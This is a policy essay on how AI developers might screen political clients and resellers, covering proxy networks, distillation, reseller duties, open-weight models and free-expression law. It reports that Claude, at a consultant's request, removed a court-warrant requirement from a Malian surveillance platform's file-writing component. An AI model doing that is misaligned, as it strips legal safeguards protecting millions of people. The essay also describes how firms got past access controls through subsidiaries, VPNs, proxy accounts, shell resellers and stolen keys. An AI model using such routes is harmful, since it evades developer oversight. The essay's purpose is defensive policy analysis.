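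OpenAI told the newspaper that nationality alone shouldn't decide access. It blocks direct use from mainland China but serves some Chinese-owned companies in places where it can enforce its safeguards and watch for misuse. A month earlier it had suspended API access for users linked to Alibaba because it suspected them of distillation, training one model on another's answers.

Anthropic is stricter. It introduced its majority-ownership rule in September 2025 because, RTÉ reported at the time, groups from unsupported countries were still using Claude through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that the rule also covers these groups' overseas operations. Anthropic restated the rule in October 2026, in an updated policy that took effect on 12 November. Many people had apparently missed the original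 announcement, because on 11 November Russian outlets announced that employees of Russian companies were about to lose access even if they worked abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) explained that the rule was a year old.

Despite the ownership rule, Ant Group and ByteDance had reportedly reached Claude by July 2026 through overseas entities, cloud services and VPNs. Chang (2026) wrote in *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* that Anthropic was stepping up its detection in response. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban* names Microsoft Azure as one of the cloud services. An ownership rule works well only against a subsidiary that signs up under its own name and answers questions about its shareholders.

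For political clients, a developer would instead need to trace shared control and shared projects. The Brussels agency's owners might have a second agency in Singapore, where no rule about unsupported countries would apply, so the refusal should cover any company the same people control. It should also cover the project, because the ministry can replace the Brussels agency with one in Vienna that has different owners and a clean record. If the Vienna agency truthfully names the ministry as its client, the developer can match the name to the earlier refusal and ask whether readers will see that name this time. If the agency lies, the developer has only the text to go on, and might notice that two supposedly unrelated customers are making the same argument about the same mine.

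### How large proxy networks have become

A proxy service is an unauthorised reseller that hides the real user behind accounts it controls. Anthropic describes services that open thousands of accounts with false identities, fake or stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, then pass customers' requests through those accounts. The best figures on their scale are Anthropic's own counts, from its description of how Chinese AI companies used such networks to copy Claude. Anthropic has a strong commercial interest in stopping the copying. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026) reports that Beijing has rejected similar claims made in a US intelligence advisory.

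| Company | Accounts | Traffic | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 requests in ten days | About 6 |
| Alibaba | More than 3,500 at the peak | Nearly 3 million exchanges a day | About 860 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 273 | 770,609 exchanges in ten days | About 280 |
| Xiaomi | More than 1,500 | More than 400,000 requests in 20 days | About 13 |

The averages in the last column conceal wide variation, but they suggest why a per-account limit would catch some networks and miss others. Six requests a day is fewer than many office workers make. Most of Moonshot's accounts also appeared to be in Singapore and Japan, where Anthropic sells Claude. To find a network like that, a developer has to link the accounts, for instance through shared payment details or infrastructure.

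A single round of bans may achieve little, as Alibaba's case shows. Alibaba had two main pools of accounts, and when Anthropic banned the first, of nearly 5,000, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the second. Anthropic attributes more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba between May and July 2026. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so the companies were apparently sharing the same proxy networks, and a newcomer might be able to rent part of one instead of building its own.

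MiniMax went further and set up its own proxy service through a shell company that doesn't disclose the connection. The service sells access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to collect its customers' conversations as training data. A check on whether this reseller was a real company would have confirmed that it was, so the useful question would have been who owned it.

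According to *Inside the Gray Market for LLM Access*, which cites the think tank ChinaTalk, developers in China can buy Claude's output through these networks for as little as a tenth of the usual price. A refused client might therefore pay less than an approved one. However, Anthropic found that some proxy operators save and sell their customers' conversations, and that the Chinese company SenseTime trained on conversations bought from such intermediaries. A consultancy that uses a proxy could therefore expose its client's strategy to whoever buys the conversations.

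Moonshot and DeepSeek forwarded some of their own customers' requests to Claude and returned the answers as if their own models had written them. A vendor that Anthropic had banned could therefore have switched to Moonshot's model, Kimi, and kept receiving Claude's answers without realising it. Anthropic would have seen the vendor's prompts under someone else's account.

### Would an influence vendor do the same?

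A well-funded vendor could probably buy access again, because it would need few requests by the standards of these networks. If LKM had made one request for each of its 8,913 articles, the total would have been about 3 percent of what Moonshot sent in ten days. Spread over 5,380 accounts, that is fewer than two requests per account, too few for anyone to notice by counting them.

Another of Anthropic's cases is closer to influence work than the copying. A commercial fraud operation ran more than 20 dating apps on which about three-quarters of the profiles were invented people played by Claude. The operation sent roughly 2.36 million messages in two weeks, and most of its accounts belonged to Chinese proxy networks. A business that can run thousands of fake dating profiles this way could presumably also run fake profiles that pose as voters.

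However, there is little evidence that influence vendors have done so. LKM, BBS, the Kenyan marketer and the UAE operator each used a single Claude account. The Bangladeshi operator had 29, the most of any operator for which Anthropic gives a number. Several operators used VPNs, foreign phone numbers or services that masked their internet addresses, which is much less work than maintaining thousands of identities. The AI companies had more to gain, since copying Claude could save them much of the cost of developing a model, and they had plenty of engineers. A consultancy that wants leaflets can try another developer instead.

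These cases may understate the problem, because an operation run from one account is much easier to find and attribute than one spread across thousands. The vendors also had no political screening to avoid, and more of them may turn to proxies if developers begin to refuse them.

Defences can slow determined users down. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported on 26 November that Z.ai had missed its planned release of GLM-5.5. One person familiar with the matter blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation. But some of those safeguards protect a model's reasoning, for example by showing users only a summary of it. A vendor that wants fifty comments about electricity prices doesn't need the reasoning, so only the measures aimed at accounts would affect it.

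Anthropic can demand identity checks when it sees signs of unauthorised resale, and it bans accounts that fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) found that by 12 November Anthropic had not published how many checks it had made or how many accounts it had closed as a result, so outsiders can't tell how many proxy accounts the checks remove. The article also describes users with Chinese passports who lost access after passing a review, while others kept theirs.

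Stolen credentials are harder still to detect, because the traffic arrives under the name of a customer who has passed every check. Criminals linked to the hacking group ShinyHunters used one stolen AI key for roughly three weeks. If a covert operator stole a key from the party committee that emails 400,000 supporters, the committee would appear to be creating fake personas of farmers in another country. The developer should treat the committee as a possible victim and ask it to replace the key before questioning its honesty. A client can also lend its key to a friend and later say someone stole it. OpenAI's services agreement forbids customers from buying, selling or transferring keys, so lending one is a breach, but the records of a loan and a theft may look identical.

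### What banks, phone companies and spyware buyers do about intermediaries

Banks have the oldest rules for customers they never meet. In correspondent banking, a bank in a small country with no office in New York, for example, keeps a dollar account with a New York bank and sends its customers' payments through that account. Under the FATF standards, the New York bank has to understand the foreign bank's business, reputation and supervision, assess its controls against money laundering, get approval from senior management, and agree which bank is responsible for what. It may not deal with shell banks, which have no physical presence or effective supervision. It generally doesn't have to check each of the foreign bank's customers.

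The New York bank has to do more if the smaller bank's customers can use the account directly. It must then be satisfied that the smaller bank has checked them and can hand over their details on request. A similar distinction makes sense for models. A firm that sells a campaign email tool decides what its product does and sends the developer prompts that it has largely written itself. A model router passes customers' own prompts to whichever model they choose, which gives them something close to direct access. OpenAI now treats routers and similar gateways separately. Since 20 November it has reviewed services that connect users directly to its models, and it requires these partners to meet its safeguards and investigate suspected violations, EconoTimes reported.

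Correspondent banking also shows the drawback of making one company answer for another. The number of active correspondent banks fell by about a fifth between 2011 and 2018, according to the Bank for International Settlements, partly because compliance was expensive. Large banks dropped smaller ones, including honest ones, that didn't bring in enough business to justify the expense. A developer could easily drop a three-person firm that makes software for local campaigns for the same reason.

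American telephone rules are more relevant to political deception, because regulators applied them to the fake Biden robocalls. Steve Kramer sent the calls through a Texas company, Life Corporation, to the carrier Lingo Telecom, which put them onto the wider network. Phone companies attach a rating to a call to show how sure they are of the caller's number. Lingo gave these calls the highest rating, which is supposed to mean that the carrier knows its customer and that the customer has a right to use the number. The number belonged to a former chair of the New Hampshire Democratic Party, who had nothing to do with the calls.

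In August 2024 Lingo agreed to pay $1 million, half of what the Federal Communications Commission had proposed, and to follow a compliance plan. Lingo must use independent records to confirm the identity and line of business of its customers and its "upstream providers", the companies that pass it other people's calls. It may accept traffic only from upstream providers that have robust measures against illegal robocalls and respond when investigators trace a call. Investigators trace a call backwards, with each company naming the one that passed it the call, until one names the caller.

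Developers could borrow the tracing almost unchanged. A developer that finds fifty invented farmers in a software firm's traffic can send the firm the dates and identifiers of the suspicious requests and ask who made them. It doesn't need the names of the firm's other customers. If the firm names another reseller, that reseller has to answer the same question. The settlement is weaker evidence that such duties prevent deception, since it came seven months after the calls and covers one company. Phone companies also have common technical standards for passing on caller information, whereas AI companies have no shared way to label a prompt with its origin.

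The spyware trade shows how resellers can obscure the end user when nobody has to name the next buyer. In 2024 Amnesty International traced sales of spyware and other surveillance technology to Indonesia through suppliers, brokers and resellers in Israel, Greece, Singapore and Malaysia. Some intermediaries' ownership structures made it difficult to tell who was selling and who was buying. A seller can truthfully tell its government that it sold to a company in Singapore, and the licence then describes the broker better than the police force that will use the product. The Atlantic Council found a gap around brokers in the Pall Mall guidelines, which suggests that governments haven't solved this problem.

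Some brokers, like many AI resellers, do useful work such as translating, installing products and providing local support. But if every reseller may appoint further resellers, the chain can grow without limit, and each reseller can meet its duty to know its own customer without the developer learning about the ministry.

### Duties for resellers

A developer could put the following duties in its contracts with resellers, cloud marketplaces and firms that build products on its models:

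1. Declare the type of access. The reseller states whether its customers send their own prompts to the model or use a finished product with limited functions. Direct access brings a review before sales begin.

2. Ask about political work. The reseller asks business customers whether they meet any of the developer's three conditions for screening, and screens only those that do.

3. Keep a file. For each screened customer, the file names the company, the people who control it and the paying client for each project. It stays with the reseller unless the developer makes a specific request.

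4. Separate the traffic. The reseller attaches a random code to each screened project's requests. The developer can then connect the requests or suspend the project without knowing whose it is.

5. Answer trace requests. When the developer sends evidence of deception, the reseller names the customer and the paying client within two working days, or within 24 hours if someone is at risk.

6. Get permission for further resale. A new reseller in the chain must accept the same duties, and the developer must know its name.

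7. Carry out refusals. The reseller stops a project that the developer has refused, doesn't readmit it under another name, and passes on the reasons and any appeal.

8. Accept tests. The developer may send invented customers to see whether the reseller asks the right questions.

The last duty adapts the method of Findley and his colleagues, who learned far more by posing as customers than they could have from company policies. Each year, a developer might have ten invented agencies apply to a large reseller, with some declining to name their client. If the reseller sells to most of the agencies that decline, its customer files are probably of little use.

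The work would be manageable for most firms. The company that sells campaign software to two hundred campaigns already meets the condition on tools for others, so the developer would screen it anyway. Checking every one of its customers, at half an hour each, would take one person 100 hours, or two and a half working weeks, and many customers would be too small to need a check. The developer could reduce the work by supplying the form and accepting recent checks by other resellers.

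The reseller would still be investigating its own paying customers. A developer should probably cut off a reseller's access to the model only if the reseller repeatedly ignores trace requests or lies, because the cut-off could also take the model away from two hundred campaigns that did nothing wrong. For a first failure, the developer could suspend the traffic it has identified and stop the reseller from adding political customers.

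Cloud marketplaces may resist these terms because they are larger than most of the developers whose models they sell. But they already hold much of the necessary information, including the billing name. As a modest first step, a developer and a cloud company could agree that a project the developer has refused can't get access through the marketplace instead, and the cloud company could check new political customers against those refusals itself. This requires sharing some names, so the developer should also share the evidence for each refusal, and refused customers should keep their right to appeal.

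These duties don't bind proxy services, which would never sign up to them. Stricter duties might push a few honest customers to proxy services if authorised resellers become slow and expensive, which is a good reason to keep the screening questions short.

### Models that anyone can download

An influence vendor could run an open-weight model without giving its name to any AI company. CGE, the sanctioned Moscow organisation, was already using its own server in 2024. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, explains that a developer can't withdraw an open-weight model after its release, see how people use it or stop them from removing its safeguards through further training.

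The quality gap between open-weight and closed models is no longer much of an obstacle. Zhang cites an estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year, and notes that they had matched or passed them on some tests. *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI as China closes gap* (The Business Times, July 2026) described new models from Z.ai and Moonshot as rivals to American ones and credited China's embrace of open source for part of its progress. The gap could widen again. The article reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to computing power overseas. But models that people have already downloaded will keep working.

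Even a year's delay would hardly matter for most influence work. The operators in Anthropic's cases wanted headlines, translations, short posts and edits, all of which a good 2025 model could produce. Persuasion doesn't clearly require a frontier model either, since a small open model with special training came close to matching one in Hackenburg's experiments.

The delay matters more for automated campaigns. In Anthropic's April 2026 tests, its strongest models could partly run a campaign on their own when tested without safeguards. If open-weight models lag by six months to a year, comparable ones should appear between October 2026 and April 2027, and users will be able to remove their safeguards. Screening access to closed models may therefore delay this kind of misuse by months, but developers shouldn't count on a longer delay.

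Running a large model takes a lot of memory. Z.ai's GLM-5.4, released on 23 November, has 750 billion parameters. If each parameter takes one byte, the model needs about 750 gigabytes of memory before handling any requests, or ten specialised chips with 80 gigabytes each. A government contractor could afford this, but a lone marketer would probably rent the model from a hosting company. The hosting company would then be an intermediary with a customer record and a payment, and it could take on some of the reseller duties above. A vendor content with a smaller model can also avoid hosting companies by running it on its own computer.

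The substitute also lacks some things that a large developer provides, such as reliable service, technical support and tools that need little setup. These matter more to commercial firms like BBS, which used Claude to build complicated software, than to an operator who just needs fifty posts quickly. A refusal is therefore likely to hinder an ambitious vendor more than a crude one, at least until someone sells an open model packaged for political work, with support.

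### After the software is built

Mali's surveillance platform, Lakana 360, shows how a ban can come too late. A consultant built it for the state intelligence service with a single Claude subscription, using the model for most of the engineering. Anthropic says the platform monitors about 25 million SIM cards on all three national mobile networks. It collects call records, text messages and voice calls, can identify a speaker who changes SIM cards, and flags people who use encryption. An officer can enter a phone number and get a file, written by a language model, on the number's owner.

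Malian law requires a court order for some of these records. At the consultant's request, Claude removed the warrant requirement from the component that writes the files. Anthropic banned the account when it discovered the work, which ended Claude's help with the engineering. But the finished platform ran on local models at the service's premises, so the ban didn't affect its operation.

Screening by type of organisation would probably have missed the consultant, who had subscribed as an individual. It could have been more useful for Anthropic to ask about the paying client when the work turned from ordinary programming to national surveillance. If the consultant had answered honestly, Anthropic would have learned that the client was an intelligence service, and a lie would have given the company grounds for a ban before the system was ready.

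An influence platform can outlast a ban in the same way. Anthropic removed BBS's account, but it couldn't delete the code BBS had already saved for targeting voters and running fake accounts. The part of the platform that rewrote news stories needed a language model, but BBS could replace Claude with an open model. Developers therefore gain more from checking a customer within the first weeks if it builds campaign tools than if it writes leaflets, because a leaflet writer needs a model for each new leaflet.

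## Free expression, privacy and equal treatment

The strongest objection to screening political clients is that a developer that checks customers in their first weeks will question most of them before they have done anything wrong. Parties, unions and charities exist partly to change people's minds, and elections would mean little if nobody tried. In the earlier example of 5,000 political clients, all but ten were honest. Some of those 4,990 would fill in the form without hesitation. Others would pick a safer subject or drop the project, and nobody would notice that their leaflets were missing.

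Screening can burden speech by restricting a tool people use to speak, even though a client that refuses to answer can still write its own leaflets. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that fell on a few large newspapers, although the papers could still print whatever they liked. A developer can fairly reply that it asks about the sponsor and not the argument, but that doesn't help a client whose sponsor would suffer if the name got out.

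### A company's choice and a government's order

The First Amendment restricts American governments, not private companies, so OpenAI can ban campaigning on its services. A state law against using AI to write campaign emails, however, would almost certainly be unconstitutional. A few local laws do limit which customers a company can refuse. Washington, D.C., for example, forbids businesses from turning customers away because of their political affiliation.

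A developer may even have a constitutional right to refuse. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote users' posts. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back because the lower courts had concentrated on the platforms' main feeds and ignored the laws' other effects. The majority still explained that a company exercises protected editorial judgment when it combines other people's posts into "an expressive product of its own", and that a state can't override that judgment to improve the balance of opinion.

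A model developer has a weaker free-expression claim than Facebook, because closing a consultancy's account isn't editing a collection of speech, and readers don't take the consultancy's leaflets to be the developer's speech. Justice Amy Coney Barrett also asked, in a separate opinion, whether a platform makes an expressive choice if it leaves decisions about hateful posts to a language model. The same doubt would apply to a developer that let a model screen its political applicants. Courts have allowed some laws that require businesses to host speech. The Congressional Research Service gives the example of a shopping centre whose owner had to admit students with pamphlets and petitions. A state might similarly be able to require developers to serve all parties on equal terms, though this is far from certain.

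A mandatory screening law would interfere in the opposite way, by requiring a developer to question clients it was willing to serve. *Moody* would probably be of only limited help to the developer. The clients would have a better case, because the law would burden their own speech.

*Moody* bears more directly on whether a law can require reasons for a refusal. Florida and Texas had both required platforms to explain removals to users. One appeals court thought explaining millions of decisions a day would be too heavy a burden, while another thought platforms only needed to expand their existing complaints process. The U.S. Supreme Court told both courts to ask whether the duty unduly burdened expression. A developer that turns down forty agencies a year could probably explain every refusal easily.

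### Pressure without a law

Officials can also get a company to drop a client without passing a law. Maria Vullo, as head of New York's financial regulator, supervised insurers that did business with the National Rifle Association (NRA), a gun-rights group. The NRA alleged that she pressed financial firms to cut ties with it and offered one insurer leniency on unrelated violations in return.

In 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously allowed the NRA's case to continue. Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote that officials can't coerce private parties "to punish or suppress views that the government disfavors" (Reason, *Unanimous First Amendment Victory for the NRA (Represented by the ACLU)*). She relied on a 1963 case in which a Rhode Island commission pressured distributors to stop carrying certain books (MTSU, *National Rifle Association v. Vullo*). A model developer resembles those distributors because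 it stands between a speaker and an audience and has other business to protect.

Anthropic, for instance, needs the Commerce Department not to reimpose export controls on its models. If an official hinted that this was less likely if Anthropic dropped a consultancy that worked for the opposition, the *Vullo* decision should protect the consultancy, but the consultancy might not recover damages. When the NRA's case returned to the appeals court, the judges held that Vullo had qualified immunity, which shields officials from damages unless they violated clearly established law. According to Mealey's *2nd Circuit Reverses Ruling In Free Speech Suit Arising From Insurance Program* (2025), they saw only a "markedly attenuated link" between lawful enforcement against a business partner and harm to the NRA's speech. SCOTUSblog's *National Rifle Association of America v. Vullo* records that the Supreme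 Court declined to review the ruling in February 2026.

To challenge the hint in court, a client would also have to find out about it. A screening statute is public, so clients can challenge it. But if the statute lets an agency decide which clients are high-risk without clear criteria, officials could use it to pressure developers.

### Anonymous leaflets and reported spending

Mandatory screening would conflict with a long American tradition of anonymous political writing. In *Talley v. California* (1960), the Supreme Court struck down a Los Angeles ordinance that required handbills to name who wrote or printed them and who had them distributed. Manuel Talley's handbills urged a boycott of businesses that sold goods from manufacturers who discriminated against Black, Mexican and Asian workers. The Court reasoned that fear of reprisal could deter people from peaceful discussion of important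 matters.

Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax at a public meeting in Ohio in 1988. The U.S. Supreme Court's *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) says the leaflets were presented as the views of "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because some copies lacked her name and address, but the Court overturned the fine. The Federal Election Commission's summary, *McIntyre v. Ohio*, explains that Ohio had other laws against fraud and libel, and that a stranger learns little from a private citizen's name about whether to believe her leaflet.

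McIntyre wrote the leaflet on her home computer and paid a printer for extra copies. A law requiring model developers to screen clients would be rather like one requiring that printer to record her name before doing the job. Courts would probably strike it down for this reason alone if it had no exemption for individuals speaking for themselves. An agency that writes for a foreign ministry has a weaker claim to anonymity than she did, and readers would learn a great deal from the ministry's name.

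Supporters of screening can reply that courts have often upheld disclosure. *Citizens United* (2010) freed corporations and unions to spend as much as they like on independent election messages, but eight of the nine justices also upheld rules that made the group behind a film about Hillary Clinton identify itself in its advertising and report what it spent. They reasoned that disclosure stops nobody from speaking and helps voters judge the message. The Court has continued to remove spending limits, most recently by six votes to three in a June 2026 case about what parties spend in coordination with candidates (Lucas, 2026, *Supreme Court Removes More Limits on Campaign Fundraising*). As the limits disappear, keeping campaign money honest depends more on disclosure.

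But *McIntyre* limits this reply. The FEC notes that the justices called spending reports "a far cry from compelled self-identification on all election-related writings". The justices also pointed out that the reporting rules covered elections for office, where money can corrupt the winner, not referendums. A screening law limited to agencies that candidates pay would therefore resemble campaign-finance law. If it also covered a union's posts against a pension reform, it would be closer to the law that punished McIntyre for her leaflet.

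### Whether confidentiality is enough

Unlike the Ohio and Los Angeles rules, screening requires the client to identify itself to a developer rather than to the public. This should usually burden the client less, because an employer who dislikes a campaign can't look up its funders in a file that only a few of the developer's staff may open.

The closest precedent is *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), in which the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a California disclosure rule by six votes to three. The rule required charities to give the state attorney general the names and addresses of their major donors, generally those who had given more than $5,000 in a year. The state was supposed to keep the names secret and use them to detect fraud. The majority held that secrecy reduced the burden on donors but did not remove it. It also held that when a government compels disclosure,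 the demand must be narrowly tailored to its purpose, though the government need not choose the least restrictive method.

About 60,000 charities renewed their registration with California each year, but the trial court did not find "a single, concrete instance" in which having a charity's donor list before an investigation had helped. The state could have asked for the list once it had grounds for suspicion. It had also accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the confidential lists on its website, and an expert for one charity found that he could open hundreds of thousands of other confidential documents by changing a digit in the web address.

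A legislature that made screening compulsory today would have a similar problem with evidence. None of Anthropic's nine investigations began with an identity check. That is only weak evidence against screening, but the government would have to prove that screening was useful. Unlike California, it could argue that a vendor that has finished a covert campaign can abandon its account and ignore the developer's emails, whereas a charity that wants to keep its registration has to answer a later request. California also argued that asking for information later would let charities hide evidence, but it lost the point because its own witnesses couldn't support it.

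Sotomayor, in dissent, would have required the charities to show that confidential reporting exposed their donors to threats or reprisals. A screening law would probably survive that test for most consultancies, which already name their clients on their websites. Under the majority's approach, a law that made developers collect contracts from every political client in advance would probably be struck down. A law would have a better chance of surviving if it made developers ask everyone one question, such as whether a foreign government was paying, and demand documents only after a warning sign. US law already bars foreign nationals from spending money on American elections, which gives the question a clear purpose.

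Officials can also seek confidential files. In 2026 the Supreme Court decided a case between New Jersey's attorney general and First Choice, a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres, over a subpoena for donor information. Techdirt's *With First Choice Women’s Centers V. Davenport* (2026) described the decision as further protection for anonymous speech. In October, a court blocked a West Virginia subpoena to environmental groups, according to Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits* (2026). The federal tax agency's donor-reporting rule also faces a challenge, according to Law360's *IRS Donor Reporting Rule Violates 1st Amendment, Court Told*.

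These groups could object because the officials asked them directly. If a developer held the same names, an official could subpoena the developer instead, and the developer might comply without objecting. Its file could also reveal more than California's, because it might contain every draft of the campaign as well as the sponsor's name.

### The European test

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression in the 46 states of the Council of Europe, but allows restrictions that meet three conditions. A restriction must have a basis in law that is clear enough for people to follow. It must pursue an aim listed in the Convention, such as national security or the rights of others. It must also be necessary in a democratic society, which means that it answers a pressing social need, the state gives relevant and sufficient reasons for it, and the burden it imposes is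 proportionate to its aim. The European Court of Human Rights leaves states little room to restrict political speech.

Two British cases at the European Court of Human Rights suggest where the limit on restricting political speech might be. Phyllis Bowman, an anti-abortion campaigner, had leaflets distributed before the 1992 election, when British law let people outside a candidate's campaign spend only £5 on promoting that candidate. In 1998 the Court found that this limit violated Article 10 because in practice it stopped her from publishing at all. In 2013 the Court upheld Britain's ban on paid political advertising on television and radio by nine votes to eight, partly because the campaign group that complained could still use other media and Parliament had examined the ban carefully.

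A screening law could probably pass this test if it covered paid influence work, defined a political message precisely and left clients other ways to write. A vague duty to identify "political users" would have trouble at the first step. European law also protects anonymity, though not absolutely. In 2021 the Court found a violation because Austrian courts had not properly weighed commenters' interest in anonymity before ordering a newspaper to identify people who had posted political comments on its website.

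Such a law is less of a burden because clients who don't want to identify themselves can download an open-weight model. This helps a government defend the law, but dishonest vendors can download one too, which makes it harder to show that the law is necessary.

Article 10 binds states, so it gives a client little direct protection against a developer's own policy. In 2003 the Court rejected a complaint from British campaigners barred from collecting signatures in a private shopping centre, because they could still reach people elsewhere. The Court left open the possibility that a state might have to step in if private owners closed off all effective communication. One developer's refusal is far from that situation, though refusals by every large developer might come close to it.

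### Dissidents, small groups and foreign providers

Some of the clients who most need anonymity have the least legal protection. In *Moody*, Justice Barrett noted that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights. If an American law made developers demand the names of an exile group's members, the group could therefore rely on the amendment if it were in Chicago but not if it were in Tbilisi. The Tbilisi group's American readers might have their own claim, since in 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the Post Office in writing before it would deliver communist propaganda from abroad.

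For dissidents, being identified confidentially can be almost as bad as being named publicly. A single corrupt employee, hacked supplier or request from a friendly government could expose their relatives. The dissident applicant described earlier could prove that it controls its channel and find someone to vouch for it, without handing over a membership list. A statute would have to permit such evidence explicitly, because a cautious developer would otherwise insist on passports.

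American courts already exempt some small groups from disclosure. In 1982 the Supreme Court held that Ohio could not make the Socialist Workers Party, which had about sixty members in the state, report its donors or the people it paid, because there was evidence that members had been harassed. The exemption for people who were paid matters here because it could cover a printer or a consultant. The Court has suggested that new groups, which have no record of harassment, can point to the harassment of others with similar views.

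Clients of foreign-owned providers, such as an American campaign using a model from France's Mistral or China's Moonshot, have a different worry, which is that screening would give a foreign company more information about them. Barrett suggested that foreign control of a platform could weaken the platform's own First Amendment claim, so a law that required screening only by foreign-owned providers might be easier to defend against a challenge from the providers, though the American campaign would keep its own rights. In January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned in the United States. The Court assumed without deciding that the First Amendment applied, and relied on the danger that China could collect Americans' data. The same reasoning makes compulsory screening by such providers look unwise, because it would give them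 a better file on each client, including Chinese dissident groups that would be safer if the provider knew nothing about them.

### Incumbents and newcomers

An established party passes the checks easily because it has a register entry, a bank account in its own name and staff who regularly handle paperwork. It can also apply months before a campaign starts. A group that forms to fight a local referendum may have none of these advantages. If it starts 15 working days before the vote and the developer takes five of those days to review its papers, it goes without the developer's service for a third of its campaign.

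The rating questions described earlier make this worse, because a public history lowers concern and newcomers don't have one. The developer still needs to ask about history, since fronts typically lack one too. But it can treat missing history as neutral and ask for other evidence, such as a meeting with the organisers or a reference from a known local group.

Screening also burdens small consultancies more than large ones. If one application takes ten hours of paperwork, a firm with forty employees will hardly notice, but a person working alone loses more than a day's income. Clients may then prefer the larger firm because it already has approval, so a check meant for covert operators could help large consultancies take business from small ones.

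### What happened at the banks

Risk checks by banks have already led to political dispute. In 2023 the British politician Nigel Farage discovered that Coutts, a private bank, was closing his accounts. He used his right to see his personal data to obtain an internal file that discussed whether his views fitted the bank's values. The chief executive of Coutts's parent company resigned after admitting that she had discussed his account with a journalist. A law firm's review later found that the closure was lawful and mainly for commercial reasons, although the bank had also considered his politics.

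Most customers can't force a bank to explain itself the way a politician with a national audience could. HSBC closed the account of London's Finsbury Park Mosque in 2014 and told the mosque only that the account fell outside the bank's "risk appetite". A customer can't contest an explanation like that, because it contains no facts to correct.

President Trump issued the order *Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans* in August 2025 in response to complaints that American banks had dropped customers over their politics or religion. It directed regulators to stop using "reputation risk" as a reason to criticise a bank's choice of customers and to look for past account closures based on politics or religion. Banks were to base decisions on individual, objective assessments of risk. In December 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, published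 preliminary findings that the nine largest had restricted some lawful industries or put them through additional review.

The order doesn't cover AI developers, but the regulator's findings should worry them because it objected to extra review, which is what enhanced due diligence means, as well as to refusals. A developer that put every gun-rights or abortion-rights group in its highest risk category could expect the same complaint. It could defend a high rating much more easily by pointing to something the particular client had done, such as hiding a sponsor.

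A weakness of the order is that pressure to serve a client can distort a developer's judgment as much as pressure to refuse one. If a government can punish a company for dropping political customers, the company may keep a deceptive vendor because the vendor has powerful friends.

### Developers with candidates of their own

AI companies now campaign on their own regulation more openly than banks usually do. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has helped fund Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes strict regulation of AI. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports more regulation. Elon Musk, whose company makes Grok, spent more than $250 million on the 2024 US election.

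If a consultancy that works for Leading the Future applied to use Claude at high volume, Anthropic would be deciding how easily its political opponents could campaign. Its staff would also see who was paying, what the messages were for and how many the client planned to send. The consultancy would have good reason to hesitate before handing over this information, even if Anthropic never misused it. If Anthropic refused the application because a contract was missing, few people on the other side would believe that was the reason.

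Developers test their models for political bias. Anthropic gives its models prompts that express opposing views and checks whether the answers show equal depth and care. In April 2026, Opus 4.7 scored 95 percent and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96 percent. Anthropic published the method and the data, and asked three outside organisations to review how its models handle political conversations and free expression more broadly. These scores are encouraging, but they cover only the models' answers. A company with a perfectly balanced model could still accept clients from only one political side.

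Checking whether two clients with the same evidence got the same decision is a better test of fairness than comparing refusal rates by party. One party's consultancies might make more use of non-profits that don't name their donors, and would then fail an unbiased check more often, so equal refusal rates wouldn't prove that the screening was fair.

### Identity data and the passport complaints

Thieves can steal any identity document that a developer collects. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had reached images of about 70,000 users' identity documents through an outside company that handled customer support. Some of those users had sent the images to appeal decisions about their age.

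ID Tech Wire's *Anthropic Adds ID Verification for Claude Capabilities via Persona* reported that Persona, which stores the images for Anthropic, may use them only for verification and fraud prevention, and that the help page gave no specific retention period. The article also mentioned a US Government Accountability Office warning about vendors that hold large concentrations of identity data. Using a specialist may well be safer than having each developer build its own archive, but a single breach could then affect many companies' customers. Tech Times UK added that Anthropic is the data controller, so it remains legally responsible for how the data is used.

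Complaints by Russian passport holders show how an identity check can look like discrimination even when nobody outside the company knows what happened. On 1 October 2026, users inside Russia, including a senior manager at the technology company Yandex, began reporting blocked accounts, according to The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026). Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in Russia, so these blocks were consistent with its published rules.

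Later complaints came from people who had left Russia. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen with a four-year visa for New Zealand, where Claude is available. He said Anthropic charged him for his subscription and blocked his account two days later, immediately after he uploaded his passport. A user in Georgia published a letter that mentioned "a large number of signals" but didn't identify the violation. Another user said an appeal had failed.

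Nobody has confirmed that nationality caused any of these bans or independently authenticated the letter. The accounts come from the users themselves, and Anthropic had not commented when Meduza published its article. Claude isn't available in China either, yet some Chinese passport holders passed the check, which is some evidence against a simple ban by passport.

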